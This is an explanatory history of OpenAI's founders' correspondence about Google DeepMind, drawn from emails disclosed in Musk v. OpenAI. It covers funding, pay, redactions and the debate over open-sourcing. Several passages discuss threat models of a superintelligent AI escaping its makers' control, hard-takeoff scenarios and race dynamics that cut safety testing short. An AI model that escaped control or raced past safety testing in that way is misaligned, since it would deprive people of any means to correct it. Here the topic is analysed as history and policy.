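# Google DeepMind as the rival in the OpenAI founders' emails, 2015–2018, disclosed in Musk v. OpenAI

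## The correspondents, the rival and how the emails became public

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Between 2015 and 2018 its founders emailed and texted one another about Google and its London laboratory, DeepMind, as the competitor they had to match. They discussed how likely DeepMind was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people), what would happen if one company alone built it, and how much money and computing power OpenAI needed to keep up. The correspondence became public after Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued OpenAI and two of the others in 2024, arguing that they had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, and both sides published old messages that helped their case.

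### The people

Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator ("YC" in the emails), a firm that funds and advises young companies, proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He and Altman became OpenAI's co-chairs, and Musk gave much of the early money. Greg Brockman, who signs himself "gdb", did the recruiting and much of the daily organising. Ilya Sutskever led the research. He had come from Google, which owned DeepMind, and was the only one of the four who had worked there.

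Several other people wrote to Musk or on his behalf. Shivon Zilis carried messages between him and OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and made some of the bluntest remarks about DeepMind. OpenAI calls her Musk's liaison. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), an annotated list of trial documents by Hayden Field and Adi Robertson, calls her his chief of staff, a title it also gives to Sam Teller, another of Musk's aides. Zilis later sat on OpenAI's board and had children with Musk. Jared Birchall managed Musk's money and handled his payments to OpenAI.

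Andrej Karpathy was on OpenAI's founding team until June 2017, when Musk hired him away to direct Tesla's computer-vision group. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," Musk wrote at the time. Karpathy was already a Tesla employee when he wrote his January 2018 letter, which compares OpenAI's resources with Google's and recommends that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla.

### DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI in 2015

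According to Field's *Demis Hassabis emerges as key figure in Musk v. Altman trial testimony*, Demis Hassabis, a former designer of computer games, founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Google had a second AI research group, Google Brain, in California, and didn't merge the two until 2023. OpenAI's founders often failed to distinguish between them, as when Musk wrote "DeepMind/Google".

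Few people in the industry doubted Google's lead. In pre-trial testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, a lawyer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether Google had led machine learning by a wide margin in about 2015, and he agreed that it had. Nadella was speaking ten years later, when Musk was also suing Microsoft, but nothing in the founders' messages contradicts him.

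OpenAI was tiny by comparison. Its founders incorporated it on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later. That afternoon, Musk emailed his congratulations to eight people and copied Altman. OpenAI's tax return for 2016, its first full year, lists 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue, nearly all from gifts and grants.

### Five releases, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released the first batch of emails on 5 March 2024, the week after Musk sued the company. They appeared in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), a post signed by the co-founders Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. The five said they would ask the court to dismiss all of Musk's claims, and they supported their account with four numbered exchanges. Axios' *OpenAI uses Musk's emails to challenge his lawsuit* (2024) says OpenAI aimed to refute Musk's main charges by showing he had agreed that it should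 raise far more money and publish less. VentureBeat noted that the emails were heavily redacted.

Musk's lawyers supplied the second batch. Musk filed a new case in federal court on 5 August 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024), and expanded it on 14 November in the 107-page *First Amended Complaint* (2024). The emails released with the expanded complaint start earlier than OpenAI's selection. They include Altman's first approach to Musk in 2015, which the lawyers called "testing the waters", according to Business Insider. Most of the founders' emails about DeepMind from 2015 and early 2016 come from this batch. OpenAI replied the next day with a link to emails it had already published and said that Musk's words "continue to speak for themselves" (Insurance Journal, 2024).

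Later that month Musk asked the court to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. OpenAI responded on 13 December 2024 by publishing a third batch of messages, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk Backed For-Profit Plan Before Trying to Stop It* (2024) recounts. They appeared in a post, OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), arranged as a timeline in which each heading makes an accusation or a defence and the messages underneath are offered as proof. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk's emails* found it "pretty clear" that the post was meant to show Musk had wanted in 2017 what he was now trying to stop. OpenAI's defence was that AGI had turned out to need billions of dollars in computers, so the post includes many technical updates from the summer of 2017, among them Sutskever's estimate of how many processors Google owned.

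The fourth batch came from Brockman's private journal. Musk's lawyers obtained it during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand documents to the other, and quoted lines from it in a court filing. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), with the words Musk's lawyers had used marked in blue. The filing quoted Musk's phrase about an "essentially philanthropic" endeavour from Brockman's notes of a September 2017 call. It left out that Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" of that sort which would also be a corporation. OpenAI also cut text from one of its own extracts, which has an ellipsis where Brockman is worrying about whether he and Sutskever had been honest with Musk.

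The trial was the last source of disclosures. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers seated nine jurors on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026). Numbered exhibits began to appear online two days later. Lawyers for both sides chose them under rules that the judge had set in *Pretrial Order No 1* (2026). Each party could use only documents on its exhibit list, and the jury could see only those that the judge had admitted or the parties had agreed to admit, unless she gave express permission. Morrison & Foerster uploaded many of the defence exhibits. The firm represents Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, as the signature block of OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) shows.

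The trial documents contained much that neither side had released in 2024, including text messages between Zilis and Musk about Hassabis and a November 2018 letter in which Musk explained his departure to Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve.

### What the black bars covered

OpenAI's published copies contain many redactions, and two of them hid the same man.

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket and to object to OpenAI's talk of open-sourcing AI (giving away its research and software). His signature was redacted in the copies available in 2024, but it is visible in Exhibit 516, which became public on 1 May 2026. OpenAI had quoted Sutskever's comment on the message, and Musk's one-word assent, as evidence that Musk never expected full openness. Hassabis's name shows that Sutskever and Musk were also privately discussing how to take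 a warning from the head of the rival laboratory.

The other case is Musk's email of 26 December 2018, in which he gave OpenAI no chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google. In the copy OpenAI released, he laments that "humanity's future is in the hands of" a redacted name, followed by a link and another redaction. Exhibit 853 shows that the name is "Demis", though a reader in 2024 could have guessed Google or one of its founders. PC Gamer identifies the link as a New York Times article about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and prints the sentence after it: "And they are doing a lot more than this." The exhibit also includes Altman's reply and a second message from Musk, neither of which OpenAI had released.

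Not all the redactions hide remarks about Hassabis. OpenAI's copy of an August 2017 message in which Musk asks the others to meet opens with a redaction. In the corresponding trial exhibit, he offers to meet at "the haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco. The redacted version of a text from Zilis about Hassabis leaves out, among other things, her sympathy for how much Musk had on his shoulders, which appears in a fuller version. Other passages are still redacted, including two in Musk's February 2016 email on DeepMind's chances. In many places OpenAI also removed the names of donors, chip designers and possible board members.

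### What the record leaves out

Lawyers and litigants picked nearly all the messages that are now public, and both sides had reasons to include ones about DeepMind. OpenAI could point to the rivalry to explain why a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Musk could use it to explain why he had funded one. The published messages are therefore good evidence of what the founders said about DeepMind on particular days, but not of how much time they spent thinking about it.

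Much of the important discussion was also spoken. Musk usually responded to serious questions by proposing a call or a meeting. When Zilis urged him in February 2018 to find a way to slow Hassabis down, he answered that it was "best to talk by phone", and no account of that conversation has surfaced. In December 2018, Altman offered Musk news of fundraising and hardware but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Brockman's journal fills a few of the gaps, but only with one participant's abbreviated notes.

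The largest gap in the published documents is the lack of internal DeepMind mail. Google is not a party to the case. Apart from Hassabis's message of January 2016, everything in the documents about DeepMind comes from people competing with it, some of it at third hand. For example, a report that Zilis sent Musk in July 2018 about distrust among DeepMind's staff begins "Rumor has it". These statements are evidence of what the founders believed, or wanted one another to believe, but they do not establish what was happening at DeepMind.

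### Which text to trust

The exhibit PDFs are the best source for exact wording. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* (2024), a compilation on the forum LessWrong, is a convenient alternative for the messages released in 2024. It appeared within two days of Musk's November filing, as New Savanna's *In the beginning* (2024) quoted it on the 16th. Habryka used AI to transcribe the documents, then checked every email against the originals and reported one wrong word, one silently corrected typing error, and one omitted email. A paperclip symbol marks messages taken from OpenAI's posts, but OpenAI may also have published messages that lack the symbol. The January 2016 exchange has no paperclip, though OpenAI quoted from it in March 2024.

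The compilation has two weaknesses. It predates the trial, so Hassabis's name is missing in both places. It also credits Brockman with a text of 4 September 2017 about how large a share of the company Musk was demanding, but OpenAI attributes that text to Zilis.

OpenAI's own transcriptions also need to be read with some care. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the court copy of Sutskever and Brockman's letter of 20 September 2017, in which they consider a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", a promise not to poach staff. OpenAI's version reads "even the non-solicit agreement", which makes the promise part of the commitment. OpenAI also gives 2:17 p.m. as the time of all three replies to the letter. In the court copy, Musk sent his second reply at 3:08, and Altman didn't send his, which professed enthusiasm for the nonprofit, until the next morning.

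Press versions are even less reliable. The Verge quotes Hassabis as denying that open-sourcing would "magically solve the AI problem", but the compilation has "safety problem", and the difference matters because his objection was about safety. The same list changes an "overrule provision", a proposed check on Musk's control, to an "overrule position". PC Gamer attributes to Altman some undated notes about "race dynamics vs Demis + brain" and suggests that "brain" may refer to neural chips, though Google Brain is the obvious reading. The attribution is also doubtful, because the notes look more like Brockman's journal, which Musk's lawyers were quoting in court at about the time the notes were filed.

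In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk six suggestions for OpenAI's board. On OpenAI's page all six are redacted, with no accompanying text. In Habryka's text the sixth is followed by a remark that the candidate headed the Partnership on AI, an industry body that Brockman believed Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". It is unclear whether OpenAI removed the remark after posting the email or Habryka got it from another copy.

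## 2015: a laboratory founded so that Google would not be first

When Altman first wrote to Musk about a new laboratory, in May 2015, he didn't explain why Google was the company to beat, and Musk didn't need persuading. Musk had known Hassabis since 2012, had invested in DeepMind and had tried to keep Google from buying it. Most of this history comes from Musk, who told it to a biographer, then through his lawyers and then to a jury, and he hasn't always given the same dates.

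### Musk, Hassabis and Page

The first meeting with Hassabis is the best-supported part of the story, because it doesn't rest on Musk's account alone. In *The Control Key*, a 2023 Time article from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Hassabis recalls that the two "hit it off right away" and that he then visited Musk's rocket factory. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, describes their lunch in the canteen there. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk, who hadn't thought of that, was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind ($5 million, according to Isaacson) to stay close to what it was building.

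According to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened his first lawsuit against OpenAI, his worry about AI grew after this conversation. His fear of superintelligent AI therefore came partly from Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory he later set out to beat. The *Complaint* adds that Musk began discussing DeepMind with people he knew, including Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive.

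Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis used to tell his staff DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his graduate students, one of whom was Sutskever. Seeing what large companies would now pay for researchers, Hassabis decided he had no choice but to sell. He and his co-founders set two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but wouldn't accept the conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind for $650 million.

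Musk tried to prevent the sale. According to his complaint, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, looked for funding to buy DeepMind themselves, and Musk told Hassabis in an hour-long call that Page should not control the future of AI. *The Control Key* also mentions the attempt, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because Isaacson got much of his material from Musk, and Musk's lawyers, writing five months after the article appeared, repeated parts of its dialogue between Musk and Page almost word for word.

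Musk warned Page that machines might replace humanity. Page answered that this would be the next stage of evolution and called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species. Musk said he was indeed pro-human. His lawyers date the exchange to 2013 in the complaint, and Fortune (2023), summarising Isaacson, places it at Musk's birthday party that year. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it at a different birthday party in July 2015, beside a fire pit at a Napa Valley resort. Musk also placed it in 2015 when he testified in April 2026, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

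The date of the quarrel matters because Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". A quarrel in 2013 would help explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. A quarrel in July 2015 would have come after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the plan, so it could have strengthened Musk's commitment but not started the project. The two men may well have had the argument more than once. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and retelling may have merged separate arguments into one.

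Musk's versions also differ in substance from the guests'. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk testified that Page thought the death of all humans would be fine so long as AI survived. Metz and colleagues describe Page as talking about a utopia in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed. That is still an alarming view for the head of the leading AI company to hold, but the harsher wording comes from Musk's memory. All these accounts come from Musk, his biographer or guests at his party, and none comes from Page himself.

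Musk's claim about Google's resources was easier to defend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports his testimony that Google at that time had all the money, all the computers and all the talent in AI. He exaggerated, but few people disputed that Google was ahead. His lawyers overreached when they illustrated this lead in the complaint with AlphaZero, which they named as one of DeepMind's "initial developments". DeepMind didn't announce that program until late 2017. The system that had impressed Page before Google bought DeepMind was one that learned to play old Atari video games.

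Fortune (2026) writes that DeepMind's sale to Google scared Musk so much that he decided to launch a rival with Altman. More than a year passed before he did, and in that time he held dinners to discuss ways of countering Google and, in 2015, urged President Obama to regulate AI. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Altman asked him in March 2015 to help draft an open letter calling on the American government to regulate AI.

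### Altman's argument of 25 May

In an email of 25 May, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and believed he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn as much as employees of a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

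Altman's opening claim is about stopping AI, and most people who have thought about it would agree that no one could have done so in 2015. Slowing or regulating AI was a separate possibility, which he and Musk were already pursuing with their letter. Altman promised that the laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". But a month later he proposed holding the letter back until the laboratory was under way. He expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

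A bigger gap in the argument is that wanting someone other than Google to be first justifies starting a laboratory only if the new laboratory would overtake Google. Otherwise Google would still be first, with one more competitor close behind and perhaps less time for caution. Altman's list of 50 names offered a partial answer. If so few people could do the work, each one who left Google for the new laboratory would slow Google down as well as speed up its rival. But many of the best researchers worked elsewhere, and Google had the money to replace those it lost or to pay them to stay.

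One could also defend the plan without expecting to win, by arguing that a strong second laboratory would keep Google in check. That argument fails if the first company to build AGI gets a lead that nobody can overturn, because coming second would then achieve nothing and making Google hurry would do harm. If others could catch up within a year or two, a second laboratory would be useful, but Google's arriving first would be much less frightening and would hardly call for a Manhattan Project. The argument is strongest if the leader would have a large advantage that a close competitor could still limit. Altman didn't say in May that he expected a race of that kind.

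Altman also assumed that whoever beat Google would be more careful than Google. DeepMind's founders had thought much the same about themselves in 2010. According to Metz and colleagues, they believed that understanding the risks made them uniquely fit to protect the world. They too started outside the large companies, but sold when they could no longer afford researchers. A laboratory that hired from the same 50 people would face the same costs, and Altman gave no reason to think it would hold out longer. One real difference was that nobody would own shares in a nonprofit, whereas DeepMind had investors, including Musk, who could profit from a sale.

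The comparison with the Manhattan Project is awkward for his case. American scientists began that work because they feared a German bomb, learned late in the war that Germany was far from having one, and finished their own anyway.

Musk testified, according to Aaj News, that "I came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people". But his own lawyers had told the court in 2024 that Altman approached him with the proposal and that Musk was at first "noncommittal", and the messages support their account.

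### The June plan and its safeguards

On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He wanted to start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters.

The new laboratory was to differ from DeepMind mainly in that a foundation, rather than a company like Google, would own what it built. The foundation would use the technology "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would receive a salary and a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth wouldn't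 depend on what they built. The person who ran the team would probably not sit on the board. Safety was to be "a first-class requirement", and which work to open-source would be an ongoing discussion. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

Five people are harder to corrupt or capture than one, but all five of Altman's candidates had made their names in the technology business, and none was an AI researcher. He also described no way for anyone else to choose or remove them. The mission's two aims were also in tension. To build the first general AI, the laboratory would have to gather as much talent and money as it could in one place, and only afterwards could it distribute the result. Altman relied on the five to make sure it did.

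The safety requirement became more concrete in the autumn. In October, according to The Verge, Altman suggested a "Safety Board", starting with himself and Musk, that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. On 20 November, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released technology that might endanger humanity. Every researcher's contract would refer to the rule. Both proposals governed only release, so neither would have stopped the laboratory from building a dangerous system, which is the harder problem for anyone who fears, as Musk did, that a superintelligent machine might escape its makers' control.

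Altman's safety board looks much like the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had already obtained from Google, which Musk saw up close. In July he had dinner with Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others to discuss the new laboratory. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against Musk, says the main topic was whether an AGI project could "become and stay competitive with DeepMind", a more modest aim than finishing first. DeepMind's ethics board, which was charged with overseeing the company's safety, held its first meeting on 14 August. Musk hosted it at SpaceX, in a conference room just outside his office.

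### "Freemind" and the billion dollars

By November Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were sending job offers, but the laboratory still had no proper name. Altman's draft papers called it "YC AI". In an email that became Exhibit 12 at the trial, Musk proposed "Freemind", which he thought conveyed "digital intelligence that will be freely available to all" and was "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the One Ring gives its master power over everyone who wears the lesser rings. Altman suggested "Axon" or something connected with the computer scientist Alan Turing. Musk liked the Turing idea but wanted to avoid any echo of the Turing test, which he felt would sound "too much like we are replacing humans".

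Digital Today, summarising Business Insider's report, says that Musk's side submitted the email as evidence. It helps him by showing that he saw the laboratory from the start as DeepMind's moral opposite and wanted its work to reach everyone. But it is poor evidence about DeepMind itself. In the lines that The Verge quotes, Musk cites nothing Hassabis had said or done to support the comparison, and DeepMind's founders had made outside oversight of AGI a condition of selling their company.

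In the same email Musk recommended an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity. This seems inconsistent with his message of 20 November, in which he called Altman's proposed structure less than optimal and thought it "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders. OpenAI published that message in 2024 as proof that Musk had questioned the nonprofit. The Verge gives only the month for the "Freemind" email, but Musk begins it by mentioning a "great call" with Brockman, and Brockman wrote to him on 22 November to follow up a call that day. If it was the same call, Musk changed his mind within two days and came to prefer the charity.

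Brockman's email of the 22nd included a draft of the public announcement. He and Altman were planning to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wrote that they should announce a $1 billion commitment, adding, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

He argued from how the figure would sound, and didn't say what the laboratory would buy with the other $900 million or how soon it would need the money. A large figure made some sense for recruiting, because a researcher deciding whether to leave Google had to believe that the new employer would still exist in three years. OpenAI announced the $1 billion and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

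OpenAI stated in March 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was about a seventh of the announced sum and not far above the $100 million that Musk had thought would sound hopeless. His promise to cover the shortfall, taken literally, would have cost him around $900 million, about twenty times what he gave.

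These figures come from a defendant, but Musk's side doesn't seriously dispute his part of them. Roytburg puts Musk's donations at $38 million or more. Musk's lawyers maintain that he supplied most of OpenAI's money in its first several years. That could be true even though he gave less than a third of the total, if the other donors mostly paid later. He had set no timetable for his donations in November 2015, and he stopped giving after he fell out with the others over control. The pledge brought in enough money to fund a laboratory of 50 people, but not enough to put OpenAI on a level with Google.

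### Launch day

On the morning of 11 December, two hours before the announcement, Altman emailed Musk under the subject line "just got word...". He had heard that DeepMind was going to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main annual conference, then under way. He asked whether Musk would object to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived.

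Musk first asked about Sutskever: "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" The laboratory was about to launch publicly, and Musk, one of its co-chairs, didn't know whether Sutskever would join as chief scientist. He offered to call anyone who was wavering. At 12:15 Altman reported that Sutskever had just committed. Musk later testified that Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, had tried repeatedly to keep Sutskever, and that Page never spoke to Musk again after losing him. In Metz and colleagues' account, Musk and Page had already stopped speaking soon after the summer party.

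Altman didn't say who had told him about DeepMind's plans, and the published documents include no offer letter from DeepMind. The rumour was plausible, since Google was fighting to keep Sutskever, but it was hearsay about something that was supposed to happen the next day. It still cost OpenAI money immediately. Brockman recorded in a February 2016 email about pay that the founding team had initially been offered $175,000 each and that OpenAI raised everyone by $100,000 the day after the launch. In return, it asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. Three days before the launch, Musk had written in his draft of the announcement that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer".

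Altman told Musk that the team was in good spirits and quoted one reaction, that DeepMind's offers "unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on their side". That afternoon Musk wrote to congratulate the staff. He told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well", but that they had right on their side and he liked the odds. He urged them to recruit the best people they could find, including brilliant students who hadn't finished their degrees, and to hire them before they made a breakthrough somewhere else.

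Brockman had wanted a quite different public message. In his November email he hoped OpenAI would "enter the field as a neutral group", collaborate widely and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He told Musk he would be comfortable with a stronger message, but he thought neutrality was the best way to build a leading research institution, because the announcement had to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Many of those researchers worked at Google or had friends there, and an attack on the company might have put them off.

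Musk told Altman on 8 December that the whole point of the release was to attract talent, and complained that he was "Not sure Greg totally gets that". Greg Brockman had made the same point about hiring two weeks earlier, but he and Musk differed over the audience. Musk wanted a text that would make ordinary people root for OpenAI, with a longer and more technical version for recruits. He and Altman then drafted opening paragraphs about benefiting humanity and keeping AI out of "the hands of the few", without naming any company.

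## 2016: the odds of DeepMind succeeding, pay and openness

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI launched, Demis Hassabis told Musk by email that its plan was dangerous. He objected to the interviews in which Musk, Altman and others had been "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He presumed Musk knew that open sourcing was no "panacea" for safety, and wrote that it might increase the risk to the world. He asked for Musk's counter-arguments and linked to a blog post that he thought made some of the more obvious points well.

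### The essay Hassabis sent

Scott Alexander had published the post, *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI's launch. He was responding to an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman whether free AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs, held by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor, much as the decent majority of people do now. He also promised, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone."

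Alexander thought they were worried about the wrong kind of AI developer. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves years, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise evenly matched. The hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him the advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and run the AI without finishing the tests.

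How bad this is depends on how fast AI improves. In a "hard takeoff", AI goes from feeble to far beyond human ability so quickly that people have almost no time to react. In Alexander's example, a system is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He gave two reasons to take the idea seriously. First, evolution needed about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. Second, once researchers have the basic design, further gains might require only more hardware. In a hard takeoff, giving everyone a copy would achieve little, because soon nobody would control any of the copies. Researchers could also learn little about the superhuman system from testing its cow-level predecessor. If AI improves slowly, many roughly equal systems will exist and people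 can correct them as they go. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made most sense in that case.

Alexander was also unimpressed by the fear that had led to OpenAI. "So Google takes over the world? Fine," he wrote, and asked whether Larry Page would really be a worse ruler than the alternatives. He would have preferred constitutional government, but he thought rule by Google would be far less bad than extinction. Musk could have replied that the two dangers were connected, since by his account Page didn't mind machines replacing people. Alexander's comparison works only if Google would be about as careful as anyone else.

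Hassabis had a commercial reason to like this essay, because a competitor that gave its work away would erode DeepMind's lead. But the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on takeoffs Alexander was drawing on, also worried about openness, according to a summary of his paper in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016). Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about code and science could make the competition so close that the winner had no room for safety. His argument applies even without a hard takeoff, as long as the race is close.

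### What Sutskever conceded

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever six minutes after Hassabis sent it, according to timestamps in the court copy reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Sutskever answered 48 minutes later, and five minutes after that Musk wrote "Yup". Neither published copy of the thread includes a reply to Hassabis.

Sutskever accepted Alexander's reasoning. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. To him, the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was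 "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term.

Sutskever's reply conceded a good deal to Hassabis, who had written that openness wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Sutskever didn't defend openness on safety grounds or repeat Altman's claim about many AIs restraining one another. He defended it only as a hiring policy, and only for a limited time.

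The weak point of Sutskever's rule is deciding when openness should end. A laboratory can close up gradually if AI improves gradually, but in a hard takeoff the warning may come too late, after the laboratory has published the basic principles that Dr. Amoral needs. The rule therefore works best when AI improves gradually, which is also when openness is least dangerous. Sutskever also didn't propose who would decide when to become less open.

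The founders were partly open about this reservation. In March a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives*, in which he wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the wording. Brockman didn't mention recruitment, and he returned to the argument that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check. This didn't answer Alexander's objection, because in a hard takeoff capabilities would no longer be about the same.

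Google's worry about OpenAI's openness was partly political. In May Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source ...". According to The Verge, Brockman planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no problem with proprietary work and might earn revenue itself one day. Musk wanted to know who at Google had called.

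### More than 10%, perhaps not 50%

On 19 February, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50% within two to three years but would likely pass 10%, which didn't sound crazy to him given DeepMind's resources.

He didn't define "a deep mind", though he presumably meant something close to human-level AI, which DeepMind had not built by early 2019. The range is also wide. One chance in ten would justify a serious research effort, and one in two something like an emergency. He went on to say that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", a rule that leads to giving a rival higher odds than the evidence supports.

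It makes sense for a carmaker to overrate its competitors, since overrating one wastes some money, while underrating one may bankrupt the company. But if two AI laboratories each believe the other is about to finish, each has a reason to cut its testing short, and a Dr. Good starts to behave like Dr. Amoral. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues along these lines that however dangerous DeepMind might have been alone, a credible competitor close behind made it more so, and that OpenAI made it easier for others to join the race by publishing its results. The founders' best defence was that DeepMind would have hurried anyway, but none of these emails offers evidence for that.

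Musk didn't think the remaining science looked difficult. He was surprised that researchers were "taking this long to figure out concepts", and suspected that linking many neural networks was the right approach, or a key part of it. He agreed that OpenAI shouldn't hire weak people in a rush, but he wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice.

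Sutskever replied that morning that solving "concepts" would not be enough to produce AI. He wrote that researchers also had to solve unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transfer learning (applying what a system learned on one task to another) and lifetime learning (continuing to learn over a long period), and that the field was doing "pretty badly with language right now". He thought the main obstacle was a lack of key ideas. Computers might also be too slow, he added, but nobody could tell yet. "Powerful ideas are produced by top people," he wrote, and he considered massive computer clusters well worth getting but less important.

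If most of what remained was assembly, as Musk suspected, Google's staff and machines were close to decisive, and OpenAI had to raise money and move fast. If ideas were still missing, as Sutskever thought, Google couldn't succeed by spending alone, and a laboratory with a few dozen excellent researchers had a real chance of finding them first. Sutskever's view was more encouraging for OpenAI, and it gave more importance to his own work as head of research. He didn't state any odds, though his list of unsolved problems suggests he would have put them lower than Musk did. He ranked people above computers at the time, but by the summer of 2017 he was pressing for far more hardware.

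His February argument is also in tension with his January one. If ideas are the scarce resource, a laboratory that publishes everything gives its rivals what they most need. The policy makes sense only if openness attracts people whose future ideas are worth more than the ones the laboratory gives away. Google's researchers also published a lot, so OpenAI got something back, but the strategy depended heavily on hiring.

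### What the best people cost

In February, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had budgeted, given "the salaries in the field" and how fast Musk wanted to grow. According to The Verge, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, alongside $10 million a year from Altman and $5 million a year from others. That comes to $105 million, about a tenth of the $1 billion they had announced in December.

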